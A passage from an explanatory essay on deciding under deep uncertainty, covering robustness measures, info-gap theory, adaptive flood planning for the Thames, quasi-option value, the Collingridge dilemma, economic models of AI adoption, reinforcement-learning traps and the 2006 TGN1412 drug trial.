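There are also several ways to measure robustness, and they can rank the same plans differently. The plant prevents a shortage in more futures than conservation does, but in the worst future it leaves the town 32 units short, compared with 29.6 for conservation. The plant does better on minimax regret, applied to the size of the shortage. The results differ because conservation saves more water as the town grows, while the plant always adds 20 units. A council that mainly wants shortages to be rare may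 reasonably choose differently from one that mainly wants to keep the worst shortage small. It can make that choice openly only if the planners publish more than one ranking.

### Info-gap theory and its critic

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a measure of robustness that requires neither probabilities nor an agreed range of futures. In his info-gap theory, planners start from a best estimate and work out how wrong it can be before a plan fails. The plan that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

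Suppose the town's best estimates are no loss of river flow and 20 per cent growth in demand. Conservation still works if both estimates are too optimistic by up to 14 percentage points. The desalination plant works only if they are off by up to about 13, so info-gap theory favours conservation.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, objects that this method searches only around the best estimate, which may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. If the town had started from a 20 per cent loss of flow and no growth in demand, the plant would tolerate errors of about 11 points and conservation about 10, so the ranking would reverse. Neither calculation covers a 40 per cent loss of flow. Sniedovich also argues that the theory is a version of maximin applied to the neighbourhood of the estimate, rather than the new kind of decision theory its supporters take it to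 be.

Supporters of info-gap theory answer that it sets no upper limit on the error. That is true of the definition, but the search stops as soon as a plan fails, so outcomes farther from the estimate can't affect the result. Sniedovich's objection therefore seems right for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the estimate. It matters less to an engineer who has a fairly good estimate of a beam's strength and wants to know how much error the design can tolerate. Planners could also repeat the calculation from several very different estimates, but that would be close to RDM.

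### Adaptive pathways

A simple adaptive plan is to conserve water now and build the plant if the river falls. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands published Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method for designing such plans.

The planners first work out the point at which each measure stops meeting the target. If the town's demand grows by 20 per cent, conservation is enough until the river has lost about 23 per cent of its flow. They can calculate this threshold without knowing when the river will reach it. If the flow falls by half a percentage point a year, conservation is enough for about 46 years, and at two points a year, for less than 12.

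They then map which measures could follow one another, and choose a first step that doesn't close off good later ones. The town might reserve a site for the desalination plant, for example, so nobody builds houses there. Finally, the planners name signposts, the measurements they will track, and switching points, the values at which they will start the next measure.

A switching point has to come well before the old measure fails. If the plant takes ten years to build and the river loses one percentage point of its flow a year, the town must decide to build it by the time the flow has fallen by 13 per cent, so the table's switching point of 20 per cent would be too late. If the river loses two points a year, the town must decide after a fall of 3 per cent, when nobody could tell a lasting decline from a few dry years. Waiting for a clear signal would then mean years of shortages, but if the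 town acted on a weak one, it would sometimes pay for a plant it turned out not to need.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences are a long-running practical test of this approach. The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, in east London. According to the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, walls and embankments upstream of the barrier protect against daily high tides, and operators close the gates when they expect a tide to come over the walls. As the sea rises, they have to close the gates more often unless the walls are raised. Frequent closures wear out the machinery and interfere with planned maintenance.

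The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, was the first British flood strategy built around adapting to climate change. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that staff check the signposts every five years and update the plan every ten. The signposts include the sea level, the number of homes and the condition of the defences. How often the Thames Barrier closes has proved especially important. Carbon Brief reports that the agency had set a limit of 50 closures a year, which the barrier exceeded for the first time in the winter of 2013/14.

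Sea level alone would have given little warning, because early readings can stay close to the plan while the possible outcomes still differ widely. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the summary of the first five-year review, put the rise between 1999 and 2014 at about 4.5 millimetres a year, slightly above the plan's projection. At that rate, the sea would rise by less than 40 centimetres between 2014 and 2100. But the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a possible rise of 1.15 metres by 2100 under a higher climate scenario.

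Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) found no reason in the sea-level readings to change the date for replacing the Thames Barrier, but the barrier's more frequent closures suggested that the walls upstream might need raising sooner. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the new dates.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
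| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new system working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency also reconsidered what to build. In 2012 it had favoured upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, farther downstream. By 2023 all the options had become closer in costs and benefits, so it kept every option open, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach. It could do this because the 2012 plan had not committed to one design.

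The plan has so far worked as its designers intended, but flood risk may still be rising faster than London can respond. In August 2026, the month the agency released a summary of its 15-year review, the *Financial Times* reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site that relayed the report, adds that closures may reach 50 a year by 2035, and that a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion.

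If ministers decide in 2040 and construction takes 30 years, the barrier will be ready in 2070, with no time to spare even under the 2023 plan. To have it ready by 2060, they would need to decide by 2030. For 2050, they would have needed to decide in 2020, three years before the agency moved the deadline to 2040.

Thirty years is not an especially pessimistic assumption, since the existing barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood that led to its construction. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke makes this comparison in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* and says she would feel more comfortable with a decision before 2040. The new dates still come from reports of advice to ministers, and the Environment Agency has said publicly only that it is assessing its options. It could gain some time by raising the upstream walls early and by no longer closing the barrier for smaller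 river floods, a change included in the Environment Agency's list of planned work.

### Plans for new technologies

London's planners know what they are trying to prevent and have good models of how water reaches the city, but someone planning for a new technology may have neither advantage. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, a companion chapter to Lempert's, apply the method to policies for developing and spreading low-carbon technologies. Those technologies are meant to reduce a harm that scientists already understand. RDM is harder to apply when the technology itself may cause the harm and experts have no accepted model of how.

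Running a model thousands of times won't reveal outcomes that its builders left out. A planner in the 1960s could have tested a policy on CFCs in 20,000 simulated futures without finding the destruction of the ozone layer. Planners can partly make up for this gap by monitoring more than the harms they expect. Regular measurements of the ozone layer could reveal that it was thinning even if nobody knew why.

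But signposts are useful only if the harm appears early enough to leave time to respond. The same condition applies to the capability thresholds at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards. With the hormone DES, the harm appeared too late. Doctors had prescribed the drug to pregnant women for about three decades when, in 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters. Monitoring the women's own health would not have revealed that danger, and stopping the prescriptions could not protect the daughters who had already been exposed.

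## When is it better to wait, and what if only a trial can teach?

Monitoring can begin only once people are using a technology. A regulator who has not yet approved it can instead hold it back until researchers know more, but everyone goes without the benefits in the meantime. An invented case shows how economists compare approving now with waiting.

A company has bred a soil bacterium that supplies crops with nitrogen, so farmers no longer need fertiliser. The regulator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance it is safe. If it is, releasing it to all farms brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it will ruin soils permanently, with a total loss of 100, whether the full release comes in the first period or the second.

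Full release now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 on average, so the bacterium would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose laboratory research will show by the end of the first period whether the bacterium is safe. If the regulator waits, she loses the first period's benefit, then releases the bacterium if it is safe and bans it if it is not. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is the better choice even though releasing now would do more good than harm on average.

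### Quasi-option value

In a 1974 paper on whether to develop wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher called the advantage of waiting quasi-option value. It is the extra value of keeping a choice open when information may arrive before anyone has to decide. For example, people who leave a valley wild can still build a dam there later, but they cannot get the old valley back once they have flooded it. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

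In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) measures quasi-option value as the value of waiting with the prospect of learning, minus the value of waiting without it. A regulator who waits and learns nothing still faces a 10 per cent danger in the second period, with only one period of benefit left. Release would be worth 9 − 10 = −1, so she would refuse it and get 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 9 − 0 = 9. Fisher proves that it can never be negative, which makes sense because anyone who receives information can ignore it.

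The result does not depend on risk aversion, because the regulator compares only averages. Economists also use the term "option value" for a different quantity that does depend on risk aversion, and *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) says that people confuse the two.

Fisher argues that quasi-option value is equivalent to a third quantity, the value of being able to postpone an investment, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in the 1990s. In the bacterium case the two differ. The regulator's best choice without research is to release now, which is worth 8, and her best choice with research is to wait, which is worth 9, so being able to postpone is worth only 1. The two values are equal when she would wait in the first period even without research.

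### Three ways the answer can change

Waiting is worth 9 only if the research is perfect. Suppose it always clears a safe bacterium but detects only 80 per cent of harmful ones. The regulator will then release a harmful bacterium by mistake in 2 per cent of all cases, with a loss of 100 each time. That reduces the value of waiting to 9 − 2 = 7, so immediate release, worth 8, is better. Waiting is better only if the research detects more than 90 per cent of harmful cases, which is a demanding standard for a laboratory study of a bacterium that will live in open fields.

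The answer also depends on how likely the harm is. With perfect research, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Immediate release has a positive average value if the chance is below 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. So between 9 and 17 per cent, a release passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even though the regulator should postpone it. An expert who puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent should both vote to wait.

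Finally, the harm may be reversible. Suppose the bacterium needs a nutrient that farmers add to the soil, so people can kill it off and repair the damage at a total cost of 20. Full release now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, compared with 9 for waiting. By waiting, the regulator would give up an average benefit of 9 in the first period to avoid an average loss of 2. With perfect research, releasing now is better than waiting as long as the total harm is below 90.

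Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, uses this reasoning to distinguish precaution from prevention. Prevention relies on fixed probabilities, while a precaution is a temporary measure that people adopt because they expect to know more later. His example is the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts CFCs, in 1987, 13 years after the first warning. Treich accepts that in 1974 the probability of a catastrophe was low and that the cost of cutting emissions would surely have exceeded the expected benefits. But he objects that this calculation ignores the irreversibility of the damage and the prospect of learning more. He does not say whether a calculation that included both would have justified cutting emissions in 1974, and the bacterium case shows that it could have gone either way.

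### When does the prospect of learning justify more caution today?

So far the regulator has had an all-or-nothing choice. But many real decisions are about how much of something to use, and the harm may depend on how much has built up over the years. Expecting to learn more is then no longer an obvious reason to use less today.

The economist Larry Epstein published a general test in 1980. It uses a curve showing how much using a little more today would change the value of tomorrow's best decision, at each probability of harm. If the curve arches like a hill, the prospect of better information justifies using less today. If the curve sags, that prospect justifies using more. The shape matters because information spreads beliefs out. A 50 per cent chance of harm might become 10 or 90 per cent, and on a hill-shaped curve the average height at those two points is lower than the height at 50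 per cent.

The bacterium passes this test. Once it is in the soil, its future value falls in a straight line as the probability of harm rises. If it is still in the laboratory, its future value falls to zero and stays there, because the regulator can refuse to release it. This second curve is convex, so subtracting it from the straight line gives a concave curve, and the prospect of research favours waiting.

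Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied the test to a substance that may prove toxic and that partly stays in the environment after use. They compared two societies with the same knowledge today that differ only in how much their scientists will learn before the next period. They asked whether the society that expects to learn more should use less of the substance now, and found two opposing effects.

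Better information makes people richer on average, because they can use a lot of the substance if it proves fairly harmless and little if it proves toxic. That gives them less reason to make sacrifices today. But it also makes their future more variable, because they will react strongly to whatever the scientists find. People who save for uncertain times will respond by using less today.

The stronger effect depends on the utility function *v*, which measures how much people value each level of consumption. Two features of it matter:

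*risk aversion* = −*v*″/*v*′  and  *prudence* = −*v*‴/*v*″

Risk aversion measures how much people dislike risk, and prudence measures how much a riskier future makes them save. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning reduces use today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In the most common type of utility function, the value of an extra unit at consumption level *c* is *c* to the power −*γ*. Risk aversion is then *γ*/*c* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*c*, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if *γ* is below 1.

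That requirement is restrictive. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of *γ* run from 0.1 to 100, and that *γ* would have to be around 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. If *γ* is above 1, expecting to learn more is a reason to use more of the substance now, as long as people can undo the build-up later.

If people cannot clean up later, there is a further effect, which Gollier and colleagues found always favours caution. In one of their numerical examples, where *γ* is 0.5, use in the first period falls as the expected information improves, from 10 to 4 if people can clean up later and from 10 to below 2 if they cannot. When *γ* is 2, the effects work in opposite directions and the result depends on how much people will learn.

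Other economists think this makes the case for caution look weaker than it is. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that Epstein's test gives only a sufficient condition, so a case that fails it may still call for more caution. They examine two kinds of case in which learning does favour less caution, and consider both rather special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* describes one kind of failure, which occurs when people are very unwilling to consume more in one period and less in another.

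The two positions are closer than they sound. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences makes caution right for every possible kind of information. A regulator with one bacterium and one research programme does not need a rule that general, because she can work out her own case directly. But she cannot defend a precaution just by saying that the science is still developing.

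### Money sunk in precaution

Precautions can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that a firm usually cannot recover the money it invests but can often delay investing until it knows more. The same is true of spending on a filter, a sea wall or a safety system. The economist Charles Kolstad observed in 1996 that if people invest in pollution control and then learn that the pollution does little damage, they cannot instantly get rid of the equipment.

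Suppose the company could build a system that kills off the bacterium if something goes wrong, so that the harm costs 20 instead of 100. The system costs 7.5. If no research is expected, the system is worth building, because release is worth 16 − 7.5 = 8.5 with it and 8 without it. If research will reveal whether the bacterium is safe, waiting is worth 9, and the company should not build the system yet, because there is a nine in ten chance that the bacterium is safe and the money would be wasted.

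Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. A government that delays spending on clean energy keeps its money but lets more carbon dioxide build up, and the gas stays in the air for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares the two in a simple model. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate might tip quickly. The same work reports that studies with realistic figures usually find that the irreversibility of emissions matters more, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon.

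The opposite result is also possible. Gollier and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Alistair and David Ulph in which, under some conditions, irreversible global warming justified higher emissions today. Kolstad found that precaution was not the best policy in a model where nobody could reduce pollution control once it was in place.

The prospect of learning more affects which precaution to choose as well as whether to take one. A government can repeal a tax or lift a temporary ban within months, though people will have lost some benefits in the meantime. It cannot recover the money spent on a sea wall. If it expects to learn a lot soon, being able to reverse the tax or ban is an advantage that a simple comparison of costs does not include.

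### The Collingridge dilemma

All of this assumes that the regulator can learn something from research before anyone uses the technology. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the problem that arises when the regulator cannot, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but do not know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, people depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive.

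Both halves of the dilemma have plausible examples. It is hard to show in a laboratory how a chatbot will affect the way teenagers learn, because that depends on how millions of pupils and teachers adapt. Once schools have built their teaching around the chatbot, they may be unable to give it up even if it clearly harms learning. Early choices also lasted in nuclear power, where military needs influenced which reactor designs the industry developed, and those designs were not necessarily the safest or most efficient.

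Collingridge recommended designing technologies so that mistakes do little damage. He advised introducing them in small steps, keeping the equipment flexible and trying to learn quickly. In the bacterium case, this would mean paying for the system that kills it off. If no research is possible, the system raises the value of release from 8 to 16, so it is worth buying at any price below 8. Whether starting small would also help depends on what kind of harm the bacterium does.

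### Trials that contain the harm, and trials that do not

Suppose that research can't show whether the bacterium is safe unless farms use it. The regulator considers a trial on 5 per cent of farms during the first period, which would be enough to find out.

If the bacterium stays on those farms, the trial is contained, meaning that any harm is proportional to the size of the trial. A safe bacterium brings 0.5 in the first period and 10 in the second. A harmful one ruins 5 per cent of the soil, a loss of 5, and the regulator then bans it. The trial's expected value is 0.9 × 10.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.95, which is almost as good as waiting for perfect research and better than releasing the bacterium everywhere at once.

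Now suppose that wind and water spread the bacterium from the trial farms to all the others, so that even a small trial ruins all the soil if the bacterium is harmful. The trial is then worth 0.9 × 10.5 − 0.1 × 100 = −0.55, which is worse than either full release or never trying the bacterium. It has the same 10 per cent chance of losing 100 as full release, but brings only 5 per cent of the first period's benefit.

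| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never release the bacterium | 0 |
| Release it everywhere now | 8 |
| Wait for research that reveals the truth | 9 |
| Release it everywhere now, if people can stop the harm at a cost of 20 | 16 |
| Try it on 5 per cent of farms, if the harm stays there | 8.95 |
| Try it on 5 per cent of farms, if the harm spreads | −0.55 |

So when the harm can spread, a small first step is the worst choice in the table, even though it looks like a compromise between boldness and caution. If the probability of danger were 20 per cent, full release would be worth −4 and the uncontained trial −11.6, so it would be best to leave the bacterium in the laboratory. The Trinity test was potentially a trial of this kind, because if one bomb could have set the atmosphere alight, testing only one would not have limited the harm.

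Containment doesn't have to be perfect. If a harmful bacterium escapes from the trial farms with probability *q*, the trial is worth 8.95 − 9.5*q*, so it is better than immediate release as long as *q* is below 10 per cent.

A contained trial must also be good at detecting harm. If it misses a harmful bacterium, the regulator will lose 5 on the trial farms and then the other 95 by releasing it everywhere. The trial must therefore catch more than 90 per cent of harmful cases to be better than immediate release. A one-season trial would not meet this condition if the damage took three seasons to appear, however well the bacterium was contained.

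A smaller trial is better only if people learn as much from it as from a larger one. If a contained trial always reveals the truth, its value is 9 minus the share of farms it covers, so a trial on 1 per cent of farms would be better than one on 5 per cent. But harm that affects one farm in a thousand will probably not show up on ten farms. How much people learn from small-scale use is central to a dispute about how quickly to adopt AI.

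### Two models of adopting AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. As long as no disaster occurs, people become more confident that there will never be one.

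They concluded that adoption should be slow at first and speed up later. In their numerical example, people initially see a 20 per cent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. Half of the industries using the technology at that point would be unable to stop using it. The probability that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

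If the advantage is 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for adopting a better technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible damage grows with the benefits. Faster growth also places more of the total benefit in the distant future, where a few years' delay makes little difference. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), states this result for damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

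Firms left to themselves would go faster than this, because each one bears only part of the damage it might cause. The two economists suggest taxes on use, or a "regulatory sandbox" that keeps the technology out of the most sensitive industries until people are more confident that it is safe.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming that people learn differently. In his model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and their chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of full adoption. At 5 per cent adoption, they have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it. He calls this "learning by doing" and the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning".

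This would change the advice about the bacterium. A contained trial on 5 per cent of farms would catch only 5 per cent of harmful cases. If nothing went wrong, the chance of harm would fall only from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent, still too high to justify a release with only one period of benefit left. The trial would be almost useless, and full release at once would again be the best choice.

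Gans finds that learning by doing can justify fast adoption, even for a pessimist, when people can reverse it. Suppose the bacterium has a 25 per cent chance of being harmful, and would do half of its damage in each period. If farmers could never get rid of it, full release would be worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10. If they can stop after the first period, a harmful bacterium does only 50 in damage, and full release is worth 15 − 12.5 = 2.5. The regulator should expect a net loss in the first period, but what she learns is worth more than that loss.

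Gans's results for the first period are as follows. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology if nobody could learn anything, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | Effect of learning if adoption is reversible | Effect of learning if adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster adoption | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
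| In a laboratory, or just as time passes | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The most surprising result is that a pessimist who can learn from a partial release should begin using an irreversible technology on quite a large scale, whereas one who could learn nothing would never begin. Suppose the danger is 18 per cent. Farmers who start using the bacterium can't stop, but the regulator can keep it from other farms, and each affected farm again suffers half of its damage in each period. Full release is worth −1.6. Releasing it on 45 per cent of farms is worth about 1.1, because the regulator has a 45 per cent chance of catching a harmful bacterium before it reaches the rest. At a danger of 10 per cent, an optimist who could learn nothing would release it everywhere, and the chance to learn lowers the best share slightly, to 90 per cent.

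### What the two models assume

The main disagreement is about whether learning requires use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning proceeds at the same speed however many industries have adopted the technology, even if none have. They say they chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, but think it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in use everywhere. They leave for later work the possibility that early adoption speeds up learning or increases the danger.

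Gans accepts that laboratories work well for drugs, building materials and many physical products, but thinks they work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A change to a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still alter behaviour once everybody uses it. Neither assumption seems to fit every harm. A laboratory can test whether a model helps someone write malicious software, but not what ten years of using the model will do to the job market.

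Gans's assumption is also extreme, because it ties learning strictly to the number of users. Regulators may learn far more from a well-designed trial on 5 per cent of farms than from careless use on all of them. Inspectors who test the soil every month and compare it with untreated fields might catch nearly all harmful cases on a small area. Whether a regulator should prefer a small trial or fast adoption therefore depends on how well people look for harm, which neither model treats as a choice.

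Both models also assume that the harm is limited to the part of the economy that has adopted the technology, so early use is a contained trial. Neither covers the bacterium that spreads from a few farms to all of them, where learning by use was worth −0.55. Gans mostly discusses lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and says that worries about catastrophe mainly concern a more general kind of AI than the one in use. His argument for faster adoption is therefore much stronger for the harms he discusses than for an AI system that its first user could not stop.

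### Why no learner is safe everywhere

Computer scientists have studied the uncontained case in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. They call a state a trap if the program can never leave it and receives very little reward there.

In a simple example, a program stands in front of two doors and has no information about them. In one possible world, the left door leads to a steady reward and the right door to a trap. In another, they are swapped. A program that always opens the same door does badly in one of these worlds. If it chooses at random, it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being trapped in one of the two worlds. If it never opens a door, it is safe but misses the reward in both. So no program can be sure of doing nearly as well as possible in both worlds.

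*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that no algorithm can guarantee to avoid traps in an arbitrary environment. It adds that most learning methods with proven guarantees avoid the problem either by assuming that no mistake is fatal or by accepting many fatal mistakes during training. The second approach is fine for a program that can restart a video game, but a regulator can't start again with new soils if a trial ruins the existing ones.

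A learner can aim for a weaker goal, asymptotic optimality, which means eventually acting as well as anyone could from the position it is in, however it got there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) notes that a learner that destroys itself on the first step meets this standard, because nothing it could do afterwards would be better. *AIXIjs* (2017) says that in uncertain environments with traps, a learner can meet the standard only by exploring so boldly that it eventually falls into a trap.

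Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a strong version of this for any program that is certain to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. Such a program has to keep trying everything, because a better strategy might work only in rare circumstances it has not yet encountered. With probability 1, it will end up either destroyed or permanently unable to destroy itself. For a capable agent in the real world, the second outcome would mean losing most of its abilities. The proof assumes that the program never finds a way to get nearly the maximum reward forever.

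Small risks also add up, as they did for the laboratories under a *de minimis* limit. A program with a 1 per cent chance of falling into a trap at each step has less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding one for 500 steps. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) concludes that programs that nobody can reset will inevitably end in a trap unless they can avoid traps completely. This is slightly too strong, because if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves at every step, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent. A program is certain to hit a trap eventually only if the risk does not shrink fast enough, so it matters a great deal whether the program can learn about traps without entering them.

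One way to do that is to ask someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a program that can consult a mentor. They showed that, in general, the program must either keep asking forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn when mistakes can't be catastrophic, the program can also learn it when they can, and the longer it runs, the smaller the share of cases in which it needs help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method, in which the program acts on its own in situations close to ones it has already asked about and otherwise asks for help.

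With a new technology there is often no mentor, because nobody has used it before. Nature sometimes provides the evidence instead. Cosmic rays, for example, had produced collisions similar to the collider's for billions of years. A regulator without such evidence is still better off than the program in the proofs, since she knows something about bacteria and does not have to do well in every imaginable world. She can also decide against trying the technology. For the bacterium that spreads, this gives up an average gain of 8 if the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, and avoids an average loss if the chance is more than about 17 per cent.

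## What makes a dangerous first trial safe enough to run?

The invented soil bacterium was most dangerous to try when it could spread, because even a small trial then put every farm at risk. But a contained trial can also end badly if the damage appears too late or can't be reversed, and a trial that goes well can still mislead the people who rely on it. Four conditions address these problems.

- *Containment.* Any harm stays in proportion to the size of the trial.
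- *Early signs.* The harm shows before anyone moves on to the next person, the next dose or wider use.
- *A way back.* People can stop the trial, and stopping it ends the harm or lets them repair it.
- *Resemblance.* The trial is enough like full use for its result to carry over.

A trial that cannot be contained or reversed endangers people while it is running. If harm would not show up early, or if the trial does not resemble how the technology will be used, the trial also endangers later users, because they will trust a result that provides very little information.

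The philosopher Ibo van de Poel gives a longer list, of sixteen conditions, in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He argues that introducing a technology with which people have little practical experience is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. He therefore adapted his conditions from three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code. Informed consent did not adapt well, because nobody can identify everyone a new technology will affect, and requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto. He replaced it with approval by a democratically legitimate body and a right to influence the experiment and withdraw from it.

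| Condition | Van de Poel's nearest conditions | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Contain risks as far as reasonably possible; scale up deliberately | What to do if reasonable efforts are not enough |
| Early signs | Monitor data and risks | Whether the harm will appear in time |
| A way back | Be able and willing to stop; avoid lock-in; make harm reversible or compensate for it | What to do if nobody could compensate for the harm |
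| Resemblance | Scale up in a way that improves learning | Whether small-scale use is like full use |

Most of his other conditions concern who bears the risk and who decides. For example, he requires extra protection for vulnerable people and a fair distribution of hazards and benefits. The four conditions cannot replace these, since a company that secretly tested a drug on prisoners might satisfy all four. He also requires experimenters to first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, which is a useful addition.

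His list seems too lenient, though, for a harm that could reach everyone. He treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and he prefers introducing technologies gradually to trying to foresee all their effects. Gradual introduction does not help when a small trial can do all the damage, as with the bacterium that spreads. The right to withdraw does not help in that case either, because withdrawing would not protect anyone from the harm.

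### The London drug trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received TGN1412, the antibody in Peterson's example, in its first human trial, and two other healthy men received a placebo. The German company TeGenero hoped the drug would treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the white blood cells.

Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the men in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006) that staff began the infusions at 8 a.m. and started a new one every ten minutes, so the last of the eight began 70 minutes after the first. Headaches and back pain began between 50 and 95 minutes after each man's dose. According to Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when staff infused the last. Within 16 hours, all six men given the drug were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing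 kidneys. They all survived, but *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody research, reports permanent injury to some of them.

Each man's dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, had looked cautious because monkeys had tolerated 500 times as much. Emens, Butterfield and colleagues (2016), in *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, explain why the earlier tests missed the danger. TGN1412 activates T cells, a type of immune cell, through a surface molecule called CD28. The men became ill because their memory T cells, which build up through repeated infections, released large amounts of inflammatory signals.

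In the monkeys, these memory cells lose CD28 as they mature, so the drug had nothing to act on. Laboratory rodents develop few such cells because they live in clean rooms. Researchers had also tested the drug on human blood cells in the laboratory, but T cells react less readily when circulating in the blood than they do in the body's tissues. All three kinds of test gave the same wrong answer because each differed from the human body in a way that mattered.

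Sources disagree on whether anyone could have known this. Emens and colleagues say the testers overlooked the difference in the monkeys, while *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* says it was unknown in 2006. But there were other warnings. Attarwala notes that inflammatory signals had risen moderately in the monkeys, and that TeGenero's own brochure for investigators said a dangerous release of these signals was possible.

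The trial met the condition of containment, because the drug could harm only the people who received it. The drug also produced early signs of harm, but the staff did not wait for them before dosing the next volunteer. Waiting two hours between volunteers would probably have limited the injuries to one man.

### How the rules changed

An expert group appointed by the British government and led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports the simplest, which was to give the first dose of a higher-risk drug to one person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop.

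European regulators issued a guideline in 2007. They revised it after a French trial in which one healthy volunteer died and five were seriously injured, as VBB's *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017) describes. Earlier groups in that trial had taken lower doses without serious harm. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) now covers each weakness of the London trial.

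- *Starting dose.* Researchers used to begin with the highest dose that did no harm in animals and apply a safety factor. They now also estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, and healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug is expected to work. Emens and colleagues say that starting from the smallest effective dose would have made the London dose 200 times lower. A man weighing 80 kilograms would have received 0.04 milligrams instead of 8.
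- *Interval.* In each group, one person should normally receive the drug first, and researchers should review that person's data before treating the rest.
- *Stopping.* Researchers must set stopping rules in advance. In healthy volunteers, one serious reaction that may be due to the drug is enough to halt dosing.
- *Increases.* They must also set a maximum exposure in advance, and review the results from one group before giving the next a higher dose.

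The guideline allows exceptions if researchers can justify them scientifically. It also recommends considering a slow infusion for drugs given into a vein, so that staff can stop before the whole dose is in the body.

### Does the case count against precaution?

Peterson thinks the London trial shows what is wrong with the precautionary principle. He reads the principle as forbidding potentially dangerous activities when we know too little about their effects. It would therefore prohibit most clinical trials, even though trials are the only way to find out whether a drug is safe for people. He sees no fundamental difference between using the principle to abolish clinical trials and using it to abolish mobile phones or genetically modified food.

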